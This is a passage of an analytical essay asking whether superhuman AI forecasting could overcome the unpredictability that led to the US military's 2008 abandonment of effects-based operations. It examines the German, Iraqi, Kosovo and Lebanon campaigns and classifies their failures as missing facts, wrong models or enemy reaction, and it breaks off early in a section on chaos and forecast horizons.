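# Could superhuman modelling overcome the unpredictability that defeated effects-based planning?

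## What did effects-based planning have to predict?

Effects-based operations (EBO) is an approach to military planning that starts with the change a commander wants in an enemy's behaviour and works back to the actions that should cause it. US Air Force officers developed it around the air campaign against Iraq in 1991. Over the next decade, other parts of the US military adopted it and extended it from bombing to war as a whole, including diplomacy and economic pressure. US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then in charge of joint training and experimentation, promoted EBO for years but dropped it in 2008. Its commander, General James Mattis, objected that EBO assumed a level of predictability that nobody could achieve.

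That objection could mean that the planners of the time lacked the data and brainpower, in which case a far more capable artificial intelligence (AI) might succeed. It could also mean that enemies and societies behave in ways that no forecaster could predict, however capable. An effects-based plan contained several forecasts, some much harder than others, and the two readings differ mostly over the hard ones.

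### Warden's five rings

In 1995 Colonel John Warden of the US Air Force, whose ideas lay behind the first draft of the 1991 air campaign, published the best-known model of an enemy as a system. He divided any organised opponent into five concentric rings. Leadership is at the centre. The second ring is what Warden called the "organic essentials", the inputs that everything else needs to run, which for a modern state are chiefly electricity and oil. The third is infrastructure, such as railways, ports, bridges and most factories. The fourth is the population. The outermost ring is the fielded forces, whose job is to protect the other four. Warden thought the scheme also fitted a drug cartel or the human body, where the brain takes the place of the leadership and white blood cells take the place of the army.

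Warden ranked the rings by importance from the centre outwards. He estimated that a state has only a few hundred vital targets, with about ten aiming points each, and that most of these targets are expensive and hard to repair. An attacker with accurate weapons could therefore hit a large share of them almost at once, which Warden called parallel attack. An enemy who loses most of his power stations in two days has no time to repair, disperse or strengthen his defences, as he could if he lost one a week.

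Warden had a clear view of what a planner could predict. He wrote the outcome of a war as a product:

(Physical) × (Morale) = Outcome

He held that an attacker can, in theory, know and predict the physical side perfectly, but cannot predict the human side in any particular case. He concluded that the attacker should target the physical side, because if it falls close to zero, the product does too, however good morale is.

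This avoids the problem of forecasting people only if the attacker intends to make resistance physically impossible, which Warden called strategic paralysis. He also described a second route to victory, in which the attacker does enough damage that the enemy's leaders choose to give in. The attacker must then predict how those leaders will respond, and can't do so from knowledge of the enemy's power generators, however detailed. Warden expected most states to make the desired concessions once their electricity supply came under enough pressure, unless the stakes were very high.

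### Control instead of destruction

David Deptula, an Air Force officer who helped to plan the 1991 campaign, gave the approach its general form. Deptula (2001) argued in *Effects-Based Operations* that force should aim to control an enemy's systems, and that destruction is only one means of doing so. For example, shutting down power to the air defences around Baghdad takes far less force than destroying each part of them. He recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* that his first attack plan had a column headed "effects".

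Two episodes in Deptula's account show what planners had to know. In February 1991 Baghdad had no power and the rest of Iraq had little, but an intelligence report concluded that the attack on the country's electricity had fallen short because the bombing had not damaged every power station on the list to the set percentage. Some Iraqi plant managers had switched off their stations to avoid being bombed. Planners watching the grid had already cut back the strikes, though damage figures alone would have led them to send more aircraft.

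The plan against Iraq's air-defence command posts depended on a judgement about how their crews would react to bombing. Weapons experts wanted eight F-117 stealth aircraft to destroy the bunkers at each of two sector centres, which would have used all sixteen aircraft available. Intelligence officers then found four such centres, each with three to five subordinate posts. One planner pointed out that if a 2,000-pound bomb exploded at the far end of the planners' own building, they might well survive but would leave. The bombing only had to make the crews in the bunkers stop working while the next wave of aircraft passed. The new plan used bombs from no more than two aircraft on any one centre and freed the remaining aircraft for other targets.

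So even a plan to attack bunkers included an easy forecast of what frightened people would do in the next hour. A government's response to months of pressure is much harder to predict. Deptula acknowledged that intelligence about an enemy is never complete, and that the enemy will try to undo the effects of an attack and may react in ways nobody anticipated. A campaign would therefore be finite, but planners could not know its length in advance.

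### Mapping a whole society

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Purpose of War* reported that US Joint Forces Command believed the value of the effects-based approach should extend beyond air power. The command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004) defines effects-based operations as actions that use diplomatic, informational, military and economic means to change the state of a system in order to achieve policy aims. The command developed two tools to find the right actions.

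System-of-systems analysis (SoSA) maps an adversary as a set of linked political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure systems. Analysts look for dependencies within and between these systems, work out how much each element matters to the whole, and ask how an attacker could exploit the weak points. SoSA is part of operational net assessment, which combines people, procedures and software to build a shared body of knowledge about the adversary, the environment and one's own side. Commanders wanted this assessment to produce a list of key nodes (persons, places or facilities on which much else depends) and the links between them, so that the United States could act on these to influence the adversary's behaviour, perceptions and decisions.

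William Gregor's *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations* reduces the logic to a sequence of effect, node, action and resource. Suppose the desired effect is that a government stops paying a militia abroad. The node might be the official who handles the money, the action a threat to freeze his assets, and the resource a finance ministry instead of a bomber squadron.

This required far more knowledge than the five rings did. Warden could ignore most of a society because he hoped to shut it down. An analyst who wants to influence one official has to know what the official fears, who could replace him, and whether the payments would continue by another route. The promoters expected knowledge to grow enough to meet this need. DAML's *Effects Based Operations and Operational Net Assessment* (2002), a set of briefing slides from a US defence research programme, postulates that more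 knowledge about the adversary brings "less risk of unintended consequences". The same slides define an effect as a physical, functional or psychological outcome, as though all three were the same kind of thing.

In its pamphlet, the command described an adversary as a complex, adaptive system and accepted the common opinion that nobody can know everything. It also reported that operational net assessment helped the American side in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large military experiment, by giving it a more thorough understanding of its opponent. However, the command was assessing a tool it promoted, and the result came from an exercise. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Deptula told a workshop of planners that EBO was "not a process" and that nobody should turn it into a technique. He called it a way of thinking, although the opening line of the DAML slides had called it a process.

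### The chain of forecasts

A plan of this sort, whatever it is called, depends on a chain of causes and effects. A strike has to succeed and cause physical damage, the damage has to stop something from functioning, the loss of function has to change how people behave, and that change has to produce the political result. The later links are higher-order effects, which are consequences of consequences, such as a change of policy that follows from a power cut.

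One example is an attack on a capital city's electricity supply, meant to make a government accept terms. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Link | What the planner has to forecast | Every link at 0.8 | Every link at 0.95 | Last link at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | The bombs hit the transformer yards | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Physical damage | The hits wreck the transformers | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
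| Loss of function | The capital goes dark and backup supplies do not fill the gap | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Change of behaviour | Ministers begin to look for a way out of the war | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political result | The government accepts the attacker's terms | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Whole chain | All five happen | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The bottom row is the product of the five figures above it. If each of the five forecasts has a 0.8 chance of being right, the plan works about one time in three. If better modelling raises every link to 0.95, the plan works about three times in four. In the last column, the final link cannot go above 0.5. Raising the other four from 0.8 to 0.95 then lifts the plan's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.41, and making them perfect would lift it only to 0.5.

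Each figure is conditional on the earlier links holding. In symbols, with S for the strike, D for damage, F for loss of function, B for behaviour and R for the result, and with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(all five) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(F | S, D) × P(B | S, D, F) × P(R | S, D, F, B)

The 0.8 in the fifth row is thus the chance that a government accepts the terms once its ministers are already looking for a way out. The chance that a government under bombardment gives in is smaller, because it reflects the doubts about the earlier links as well. The forecast for later links also depends on how the earlier ones came to hold. When Iraqi managers switched off their own stations, the attacker got the loss of function he wanted without the damage, but an intact station can start up again.

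The product is also only the chance that the plan works as the planner intended. A government may instead give in because an ally deserts it or it runs out of money. The overall chance of a good result can therefore be higher than the product, and a good result does not prove that the chain was right.

Some analysts made this uncertainty explicit from the start. In *Effects-Based Operations*, written for the research institute RAND, Davis (2001) defined such operations as including direct, indirect and cascading effects that force may achieve "with different degrees of probability". He wanted planners to report a most likely, a best and a worst outcome, with the best and worst set at roughly 90 per cent limits. In one of his examples, long-range weapons attack an invading army. In conventional models, the army fights on until it has suffered massive losses. Davis instead treated the break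 point, the level of loss at which a force gives up, as a random variable that depends on factors such as morale and cohesion. With that change, concentrating fire on the leading units looked unlikely to do worse than the standard plan and might halt the invasion much sooner. A commander can accept such a plan without knowing the break point. But if the plan also requires ground troops in the army's path, uncertainty about the break point could get them killed, and Davis concluded that he would keep them out unless other measures greatly reduced the danger.

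### What Mattis rejected and what he kept

In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008), General Mattis ordered his command to immediately stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and concepts of effects-based operations (EBO), operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis. He expressly excluded NATO's version from the order. He cited nine faults that the US Army, the Marine Corps and other observers had found in EBO. Four concern forecasting: EBO assumed an unachievable level of predictability, could not anticipate how complex systems such as leaderships, societies and political systems would react, required an unattainable level of knowledge about the enemy, and discounted human passion, imagination, willpower and unpredictability. The other five concern how headquarters work: too much prescription, too much centralisation, staffs leading instead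 of commanders, unclear direction to subordinates, and vocabulary that officers found hard to understand. Better forecasting would do little to fix most of those five. Mattis also cited several campaigns, from the Gulf in 1991 to Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, as evidence that the approach had disappointed in practice.

Mattis wrote that effects-based thinking had proved useful against "well-defined, closed systems such as power grids, road networks, or railway infrastructure". A closed system in this sense has parts and responses that are fixed enough for a planner to work out in advance. A power grid fits this description for a few days, because physics determines where the current flows when a line goes down. After that, engineers start to reroute power, make repairs and bring in generators. Mattis also kept the analysis of nodes for choosing targets, regular assessment of progress,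 and the study of a society's history, culture and politics. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported him telling reserve officers that the approach was sound for taking down a power grid but out of place in real war.

His distinction falls between the third and fourth links of the chain. He trusted planners to forecast the damage and the blackout but did not trust anyone to forecast what a government would do about it.

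Mattis's claim about the future is the strongest in the document. He called technology and training key enablers, but wrote that "no amount of technology or training" would allow American forces to "accurately predict reactions of complex systems". He argued that operating environments contain an infinite number of variables, that the knowledge required is out of reach, and that the enemy has free will, shown in courage, imagination and resolve. A large number of variables does not by itself make a system unpredictable, since the air in a room has more molecules than anyone could track and its pressure is still easy to forecast. The argument from the enemy's will is stronger, but Mattis based it on experience, history and the nature of war, and did not measure how far prediction could go.

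Mattis leaned in part on a 2004 article in the *Australian Army Journal* by two Australian officers, Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen. They argued, in Gregor's summary, that war is highly complex and verges on chaos, and that reductive scientific deduction cannot master it. Mattis quoted their more cautious remark that the aspirations of EBO's supporters were laudable but "may not be achievable, particularly in the land warfare environment". He also credited Clausewitz with a sentence to the effect that chance, uncertainty and friction make even the first-order consequences of military action highly conjectural. His footnote there cites Kelly and Kilcullen's article, not Clausewitz, so it doesn't establish that the wording is Clausewitz's. The claim also goes further than Mattis's own position, because if even first-order consequences were so uncertain, a planner could not count on taking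 down a power grid either.

### Two explanations of the failure

EBO's defenders replied that Mattis had condemned a distortion. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* found a disconnect between the practice he described and the concept's original intent. Gregor, who taught at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, went further and accused the critics of arguing from philosophy instead of fact. He wrote that EBO had never assumed rigid chains of cause and effect, and that its critics had attributed them to it. He granted that studying cause and effect in a counterinsurgency will never produce certainty, because in social life the same action does not always produce the same result. But he argued that patterns in many records, gathered over years, can give a planner more confidence. He thought the United States should have had such records from Iraq and Afghanistan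 but had failed to collect them. He added that the early products of system-of-systems analysis were only collections of facts, because nobody had first defined the problem they were meant to solve.

This quarrel rests on a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty is the part that more data, better models or more computation would remove. If the attacker's analysts have missed a diesel generator in a ministry's basement, their forecast of the blackout is wrong, but a better source could correct it. Irreducible uncertainty is the part that remains for any modeller that could exist in the situation. If a ruler will settle a question by a random draw tomorrow, the most that anyone can know today is the odds. Irreducible uncertainty also includes facts that nobody could gather in time, which stay unknown even to a perfect reasoner.

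Superhuman modelling means prediction by an AI that far exceeds the best human analysts in data, speed and quality of inference, but is still limited by physics and by what it can observe. It could read every intercepted message and infer the generator's existence from a fuel invoice, but it could not read a message that nobody had intercepted or detect an intention that nobody had yet formed.

The first explanation of the failure is ignorance. The analysts had thin data, crude models and too little time, and they tried to describe a foreign society with the staff of a military headquarters. Gregor's complaint about the missing records supports this explanation, as does part of Davis's argument. Davis called the existing methods inadequate, set their improvement as a "grand challenge" for analysts, and expected it to take years.

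The rival explanation is that the enemy was the obstacle to prediction. Leaders, armies and populations respond to what is done to them, change their minds and try not to do what the attacker expects. On this view, even a perfect staff would have faced the same obstacle. Mattis holds this view, as do Kelly and Kilcullen. Davis gives it some support, since he also warned that uncertainty in effects-based work is "often inherent" and that a single best estimate can be dangerous.

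The two accounts can each be right about different links in the chain, but they disagree about how much a better modeller could improve forecasts of the last two. If the problem was ignorance, a good enough AI could forecast a government's decision almost as well as engineers forecast the behaviour of a power grid. If the problem lies in the enemy, the accuracy of that forecast has a limit however good the AI is, and this limits the value of any improvement the AI makes in predicting the earlier links.

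## Which of its failures came from ignorance?

Forecasts of this kind went wrong in five well-documented campaigns: the American raids on German ball-bearing factories in 1943, the air war against Iraq in 1991, NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, the American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, and Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006. In each case, the planners may have lacked a fact, such as the location of a factory, or had the facts but used a wrong model of how the enemy's economy or government worked. The enemy may also have acted to defeat the attack, or the planners' own organisation may have failed to act on what it knew. A superhuman modeller could help most with missing facts and wrong models, but could do little about a government that ignores advice. The enemy's reactions are harder to classify, because a good analyst can foresee some of them.

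### Germany, 1943

The plan for bombing Germany had the same form as EBO, though the officers who drew it up did not use the term. A group of American experts had studied German industry and concluded that destroying about sixty targets, and keeping them out of action, would gravely impair, and might paralyse, the Axis war effort in the west. The Combined Chiefs of Staff's *Plan for Combined Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (1943) named 76 targets in six industries. One was ball bearings, which almost every machine with moving parts needs and only a few German plants made. The planners expected to eliminate 76 per cent of ball-bearing production, with "immediate and critical repercussions" on the output of tanks, aircraft and guns.

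About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), based on German records and interrogations of German officials, records that 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943 and that production there in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again damaged the plants severely, but the Germans shot down 62 of the 228 bombers and damaged another 138. The Americans could not sustain such losses and stayed away for four months. By the autumn of 1944 production had fully recovered, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

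The bombs hit the factories and the supply of new bearings fell steeply, but weapons output did not fall with it. German firms had large stocks of bearings. The raids wrecked buildings far more than the machine tools inside them, which the Survey found to be common in such attacks. Much of German industry still worked a single shift, so it also had plenty of spare capacity. The government then gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials, dispersed the industry, and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing.

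The heavy losses came from American commanders' mistaken belief that well-armed bombers in close formation could fight their way deep into Germany without fighter escorts. They had little evidence for this. Planners counted twelve of the twenty missions flown between January and early April 1943 as highly effective, and from this they assumed that two-thirds of future missions would succeed. Most daylight raids up to then had struck targets near the coast. The Combined Chiefs of Staff did know of the danger, since their plan warned that a growing German fighter force could make daylight bombing unprofitable. Truxal (2011), in *The Failed Bombing Offensive*, partly blames the alliance, arguing that the British and Americans agreed to a flawed plan because they had fundamental differences over bombing.

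Ignorance also led the Allies to pass over good targets. They debated attacking German power stations but never did, partly because they believed that the Germans could cover a loss in one region by switching power from another. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that this was false. Germany's electricity supply had been precarious since the start of the war, and secret minutes record officials' fear that the Allies would discover how vulnerable it was. Destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Mattis trusted planners to forecast closed systems such as power grids, but the Allied planners misjudged this one because they lacked facts that German officials had written down. Nobody can be sure, however, that the attack would have worked as well as the Survey thought.

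Something similar happened with synthetic rubber. In June 1943, 183 American bombers attacked the plant at Hüls, which had about 30 per cent of Germany's capacity, and shut it down for a month. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, the lost output was enough to cut Germany's reserves to about six weeks' supply, and three to five more strong attacks would have finished off the plant. Allied intelligence misjudged both the damage and the wider shortage. The Allies made no second major raid, and in March 1944 the plant reached its highest output.

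Germany's repair work can't fully explain why the ball-bearing raids failed, because Germany responded in much the same way when the Allies turned to its synthetic oil plants in May 1944, and those raids succeeded. Another official received overriding priority and put up to 350,000 men to work on repairs, dispersal and underground plants. This time the bombers came back whenever a plant reopened. The largest plant, Leuna, was attacked 22 times and produced an average of 9 per cent of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Monthly output from the synthetic plants fell from about 310,000 tons before the attacks to 17,000 tons in September. By then the Allies had many more bombers and long-range escorts, while Germany had little fuel in reserve and could not easily disperse such large chemical works. A good modeller in 1943 could have predicted that Germany would repair and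 disperse its bearing plants, and estimated how long each industry would take to recover, but the Allies would still have lacked the aircraft to go back.

The plan also aimed to undermine German morale, and it did. The Survey's interviewers found that people under the bombing lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and would have voted to leave the war if they could. Most went on working anyway, because they lived in a police state and lacked either the will or the means to resist. The Allies had predicted the change of mood but had the wrong model of its effects. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, had far better information and may have made the same mistake. After British raids destroyed about a third of Hamburg's houses in the summer of 1943, he told Hitler that the war might end quickly if such attacks continued. The British destroyed many more cities, and the war lasted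 another 21 months. But no later raid shocked Germany as much as those on Hamburg, so this was not a clean test of Speer's forecast.

### Iraq, 1991

In 1991 American planners had accurate weapons and command of the air, and they specified the effect they wanted from each group of targets. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, later compared these aims with the results. Davis adapted the comparison for his RAND monograph, and most of it appears here in shortened form.

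| Targets | Planned effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | Suppress defences at medium and high altitude; contain or destroy the air force | The defence network came apart, but low-altitude guns and missiles survived; Iraqi aircraft fled to Iran |
| Electricity | Shut down the national grid with little lasting damage | The grid shut down quickly, with some unintended damage |
| Oil | Cut the flow of fuel to the army | Refining fell by 94 per cent; Iraq lost 20 per cent of its fuels and lubricants |
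| Leadership and communications | Disrupt the government and isolate Saddam Hussein | Saddam survived; telecommunications were much weaker but still worked; nobody knows how far the government was disrupted |
| Special weapons and missiles | Destroy chemical, biological and nuclear programmes; suppress missile fire | Only some chemical weapons destroyed; nuclear programme merely "inconvenienced"; missile fire somewhat lower |
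| Railways and bridges | Cut supply lines to the forces in and around Kuwait | All the bridges fell, but the Iraqis found ways round them |
| Ground forces | Destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, and halve the effectiveness of the army | Much less effect than intended on the Guard; severe losses or collapsed morale in front-line units |

Many of these results fit Mattis's distinction between closed systems and the people who run a country. The attacks on electricity and refining went roughly as planned, while their effect on the leadership remained unclear even after the war. The nuclear programme does not fit, because a laboratory is as physical a target as a power station. The planners did not know where most of the programme was. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993) recorded that the target list had two nuclear sites when the war began, and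 that United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty.

The intelligence on chemical weapons had similar gaps. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, found that intelligence agencies had not identified all the sites connected with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It compared 34 sites that the CIA had listed as suspected parts of the chemical programme with more than 60 locations that inspectors later visited in connection with chemical weapons. An inspection does not prove that a site had weapons, so the true gap may have been smaller.

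These facts were missing, but Iraq had worked to hide them. It had concealed a large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Inspectors learned of the programme after the Gulf War, with the help of a defector. An AI that could read every purchase order for magnets and copper might have inferred much earlier that the programme existed. It would have had less evidence about Iraq's mobile missile launchers, whose crews hid them, used decoys and drove away soon after firing. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of these launchers.

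Davis also lists the expectation that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam after the war as an intelligence failure. Revolts broke out in the south and the north in March 1991, and Saddam's troops crushed them. As in Germany, the public mood changed roughly as the attackers hoped, but the government stayed in power.

### Two attempts to predict leaders, 1999 and 2003

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from Kosovo. Davis reports that almost all the alliance's officials expected him to capitulate immediately, but the bombing lasted 78 days. Davis thought we might never know exactly why Milošević gave in when he did. The air attacks had become more effective, NATO was preparing for a ground invasion, political trouble was growing inside Serbia, and Milošević may have been exhausted. The forecast of a quick surrender was clearly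 wrong, but without knowing what persuaded him, nobody can say with confidence what a correct model would have contained.

Davis placed this episode in a list of major intelligence failures that starts with Pearl Harbor. Most of them concern a leader's intentions. Stalin misread Hitler before the German invasion of 1941, and American officials misread Saddam before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Davis collected only failures, so we can't tell from the list how often such forecasts succeed. At least one failure may also have come from a missing fact. Experts in 1978 expected the Shah of Iran to use naked force to keep power, but he did not. Davis mentions the Shah's failing health as a possible reason. The Shah had kept his cancer secret, so analysts with his medical records might have better forecast what looked like a purely personal choice.

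A much simpler gap in knowledge led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office a few hundred metres away. Its officers used an unsound method to locate the office. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address, although diplomats in Belgrade knew the new one.

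In 2003 the United States opened its invasion of Iraq with an attack on a farm outside Baghdad where it wrongly believed Saddam was staying. *Off Target* (Human Rights Watch, 2003) counted fifty American air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, none of which killed its target. Many of the strikes relied on satellite phone signals, which could locate a phone only to within about 100 metres. In a city, a circle of that radius contains dozens of houses, and someone other than the target might have the phone.

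The planners again lacked a fact, and this one might be out of date within an hour. Better inference could have helped them choose among the houses, but a leader who moves often and stays off the phone leaves little evidence to infer from. Even a successful strike might not have produced the intended political result. American troops captured Saddam in December 2003, and the insurgency grew during the following year. His government had fallen before his capture, so this doesn't show what his death in March would have done.

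### Lebanon, 2006

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captured two Israeli soldiers in a raid across the border. Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was an air force officer and relied at first on air strikes. That spring his army had adopted a new doctrine that drew heavily on effects-based operations (EBO). Matthews (2008), in *We Were Caught Unprepared*, reported that many Israeli officers could not understand the doctrine's language.

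Israeli aircraft did well against the targets that intelligence officers had spent years locating, and destroyed many of Hezbollah's long-range rocket launchers on the first night. Air strikes never stopped the short-range rockets, which were small, numerous and well hidden. Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 rockets in 34 days, including more than 200 on the last day before the ceasefire.

Israel could have foreseen this. The Winograd Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, concluded in its interim report of 2007 that the government had decided to strike without a detailed plan. It also found that a strike was bound to bring rocket fire on northern Israel, and that only a long ground operation could have stopped it. Kober (2008), in *The Israel Defense Forces in the Second Lebanon War*, listed other causes of the army's poor performance: its leaders were slow to see that they were at war, years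 of policing the occupied territories had eroded its fighting skills, the ministers in charge were inexperienced, and there was too much faith in new military technology. A better forecast would have corrected only some of these problems, and only if the ministers had heeded it.

Hezbollah's leaders had not forecast the war any better. Hassan Nasrallah, who led the movement, said on television after the ceasefire that he would not have ordered the capture of the soldiers if he had known it would lead to such a war. He had political reasons to say so, because much of southern Lebanon was in ruins.

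### Friction and local knowledge

Barry Watts, a former Air Force officer who had worked on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, asked in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996) whether technology could ever remove errors like these. He concluded that no technology would eliminate friction, Clausewitz's word for everything that makes real war differ from war on paper. Watts argued that friction comes from people's physical and mental limits, the scattering of information among places and people, and nonlinearity, meaning that a small cause can have a very large effect.

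An AI would remove many of the planners' human limits, because it does not get tired and can compare every report with every other. The people who fly the aircraft and approve the plans would still have their limits, and so would the enemy's leaders. If exhaustion helped end the Kosovo war, an attacker would have needed to know how tired Milošević was.

Nonlinearity is a different kind of obstacle. Where small differences grow quickly, an analyst needs ever more precise information to forecast a little further ahead. How much this limits a forecast depends on the system.

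Watts's point about scattered information draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because they could never collect the knowledge they needed. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as a machine that stands idle or a ship about to sail half-empty. The person on the spot often never writes these facts down, and the facts change before they can reach the planners. Statistics leave them out by adding together things that differ in the ways that matter. Hayek's solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, although hardly any of them know why it became scarce.

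By the same reasoning, a foreman in Schweinfurt would have known how many bearings were in his storeroom and which machines still ran, but no headquarters in London could have collected a thousand such facts.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case. AI can turn knowledge that was once only in people's heads into records others can use, and it can process far more information than any human planner. Both changes make it easier to centralise decisions. The argument is about economies, where workers may object to having their know-how recorded but are seldom put in physical danger by it. In war, it applies best to the attacker's own side. An AI with access to what American and allied diplomats knew could have caught the mistake about the Chinese embassy. But the enemy's foreman has every reason to hide what he knows or lie about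 it, since the attacker could use it to bomb him.

Attackers can still learn a good deal from scraps. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks and their parts. If the numbers run from 1 upwards without gaps, and the captured tanks are a random sample, a good estimate of the total N is

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

where m is the highest serial number seen and k is the number of tanks in the sample. Ten captured tanks with a highest number of 200 would suggest a total of about 219. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the results with German records. For August 1942, ordinary intelligence had put monthly output at 1,550 tanks and the serial numbers at 327. The Germans had in fact made 342. So part of what looked like missing information was available to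 anyone who reasoned well enough from captured equipment, and a superhuman modeller should find many more such cases. The method breaks down if the enemy learns of it and numbers his tanks at random.

### The reply from the advocates of airpower

Supporters of EBO dispute that it failed at all. In its editorial on Mattis's order, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that airmen thought the method had been proven in Iraq in 1991, in Kosovo in 1999 and in the opening phase of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. They also believed that an effects-based approach could have helped prevent the disaster in Iraq after 2003, because it would have made planners define the outcome they wanted and work out what resources they would need. General Tommy Franks, the American commander, had planned only for the main phase of combat.

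The 1991 scorecard partly supports them, since the attack on the electricity grid achieved its immediate purpose. Kosovo is weaker evidence. The editorial credits planned strikes on valuable targets with forcing Belgrade to surrender, but Davis wrote that the attackers used long-range weapons inefficiently for most of that war. He added that the Air Force's generals were no more hopeful than anyone else that the bombing would make Milošević concede, so the campaign's success is poor evidence that they could predict its effects.

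Others argue that the method was never properly tried. Jeffrey Hukill, a retired officer who had taught Air Force doctrine, wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the original concept never included a claim to complete knowledge of the enemy or complete predictability. He blamed Joint Forces Command for introducing such claims with two added tools. In his account, operational net assessment was supposed to provide near-perfect awareness of the battlefield, and system-of-systems analysis reduced living opponents to simple formulas. He objected that the second tool rested on a confusion between structural complexity, which comes from the number of parts in a system, and interactive complexity, which comes from how the parts respond to one another. The Air Force had protested strongly, but mostly in doctrine offices and colleges where few outsiders would notice.

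Hukill's evidence is official doctrine, including an Air Force manual's statement that prediction "can never be a perfect science in a world of complex systems". This shows that Mattis's criticism did not fit everything the Air Force taught. It is weaker evidence of what the founders intended, because Hukill concedes that Air Force doctrine explained the concept well only from 2004 and joint doctrine only from 2006. Before then, each organisation had its own version. If supporters can credit every success to the concept and blame every failure on a distorted version of it, no campaign can count against it. In a fair test, planners would write down each link of their forecast in advance and someone else would score it. The 1991 comparison came close to this for the physical targets.

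Some officers sympathetic to EBO, such as Colonel J. F. Cottingham, accepted that its broader form, which also uses diplomacy and economic pressure, still needed technologies to make it practical. Writing in *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations*, a Canadian collection edited by English and Coombs (2008), Cottingham considered the version for winning battles fairly mature. His account attributes the broader version's problems to ignorance, and advanced AI is an obvious candidate for the missing technology. Davis was less sure that tools would be enough. He traced most of the failures to war taking place in a complex adaptive system, one whose parts keep adjusting to one another, and he held that such systems are effectively unpredictable in at least some conditions.

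### Sorting the failures

The table lists the main cause of each failure and the most plausible alternative. The last column gives an estimate of whether superhuman modelling would have helped, given only the information an attacker could have collected at the time.

| Failure | Main cause | Rival reading | Would superhuman modelling have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943: fewer bearings did not mean fewer weapons | Missing fact: stocks and spare capacity | Enemy reaction: dispersal and redesign | Yes |
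| 1943: bombers without escorts suffered heavy losses | Wrong model | Enemy reaction: a stronger fighter force | Yes |
| 1943: the Allies left the power grid alone | Missing fact | Wrong model of the grid | Yes |
| 1943: low morale did not stop Germans working | Wrong model | Enemy reaction: police control | Probably |
| 1991: most nuclear sites were not on the target list | Missing fact | Enemy reaction: concealment | Partly |
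| 1991: mobile missile launchers survived | Enemy reaction | Missing fact: where they were | Partly |
| 1991: Saddam stayed in power | Wrong model | Enemy reaction: his troops crushed the revolts | Unclear |
| 1999: Milošević did not give in at once | Wrong model | Enemy reaction: he chose to hold out | Unclear |
| 1999: bombs hit the Chinese embassy | Missing fact | Planners' organisation | Yes |
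| 2003: Iraqi leaders survived fifty strikes | Missing fact | Enemy reaction: they kept moving | Partly |
| 2006: air strikes did not stop the rockets | Planners' organisation | Wrong model: faith in air strikes | A little |

Missing facts and wrong models are the main cause in nine of the eleven rows, and enemy reaction in only one. Choosing the rival reading every time would raise the count for enemy reaction to seven. The choice often depends on how far back one traces the cause. For example, American planners did not know where Iraq's nuclear sites were because Iraq had hidden them, so that failure can be attributed to ignorance or to enemy reaction. The selection of failures is also a judgement, and another author might split the Lebanon war into several rows or leave out the embassy.

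Hindsight probably makes the "yes" answers too generous. The Survey had Germany's secret minutes in 1945, whereas an AI in 1943 would have had to guess their contents from intercepted messages, aerial photographs and pre-war engineering journals. The "unclear" answers are unclear because historians still disagree about why Milošević gave in. None of the plain "yes" answers depends on predicting what an enemy ruler would decide.

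## How far ahead could a better model see in a chaotic system?

Chaos is an extreme case of the nonlinearity that Watts counted among the sources of friction. A chaotic system follows fixed rules without randomness, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. In weather, the best-studied example, nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts slightly wrong and gets worse. A better forecaster can postpone the point where the forecast becomes useless, and a short formula gives the length of the delay.

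### The cost of seeing further

Suppose that a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount d. After a time t, the error is about

error = d · exp(t/T)

where T is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The forecast fails when the error reaches D, the largest error that its user can tolerate. Setting d · exp(t/T) equal to D and solving for t gives the horizon:

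horizon = T · ln(D/d)

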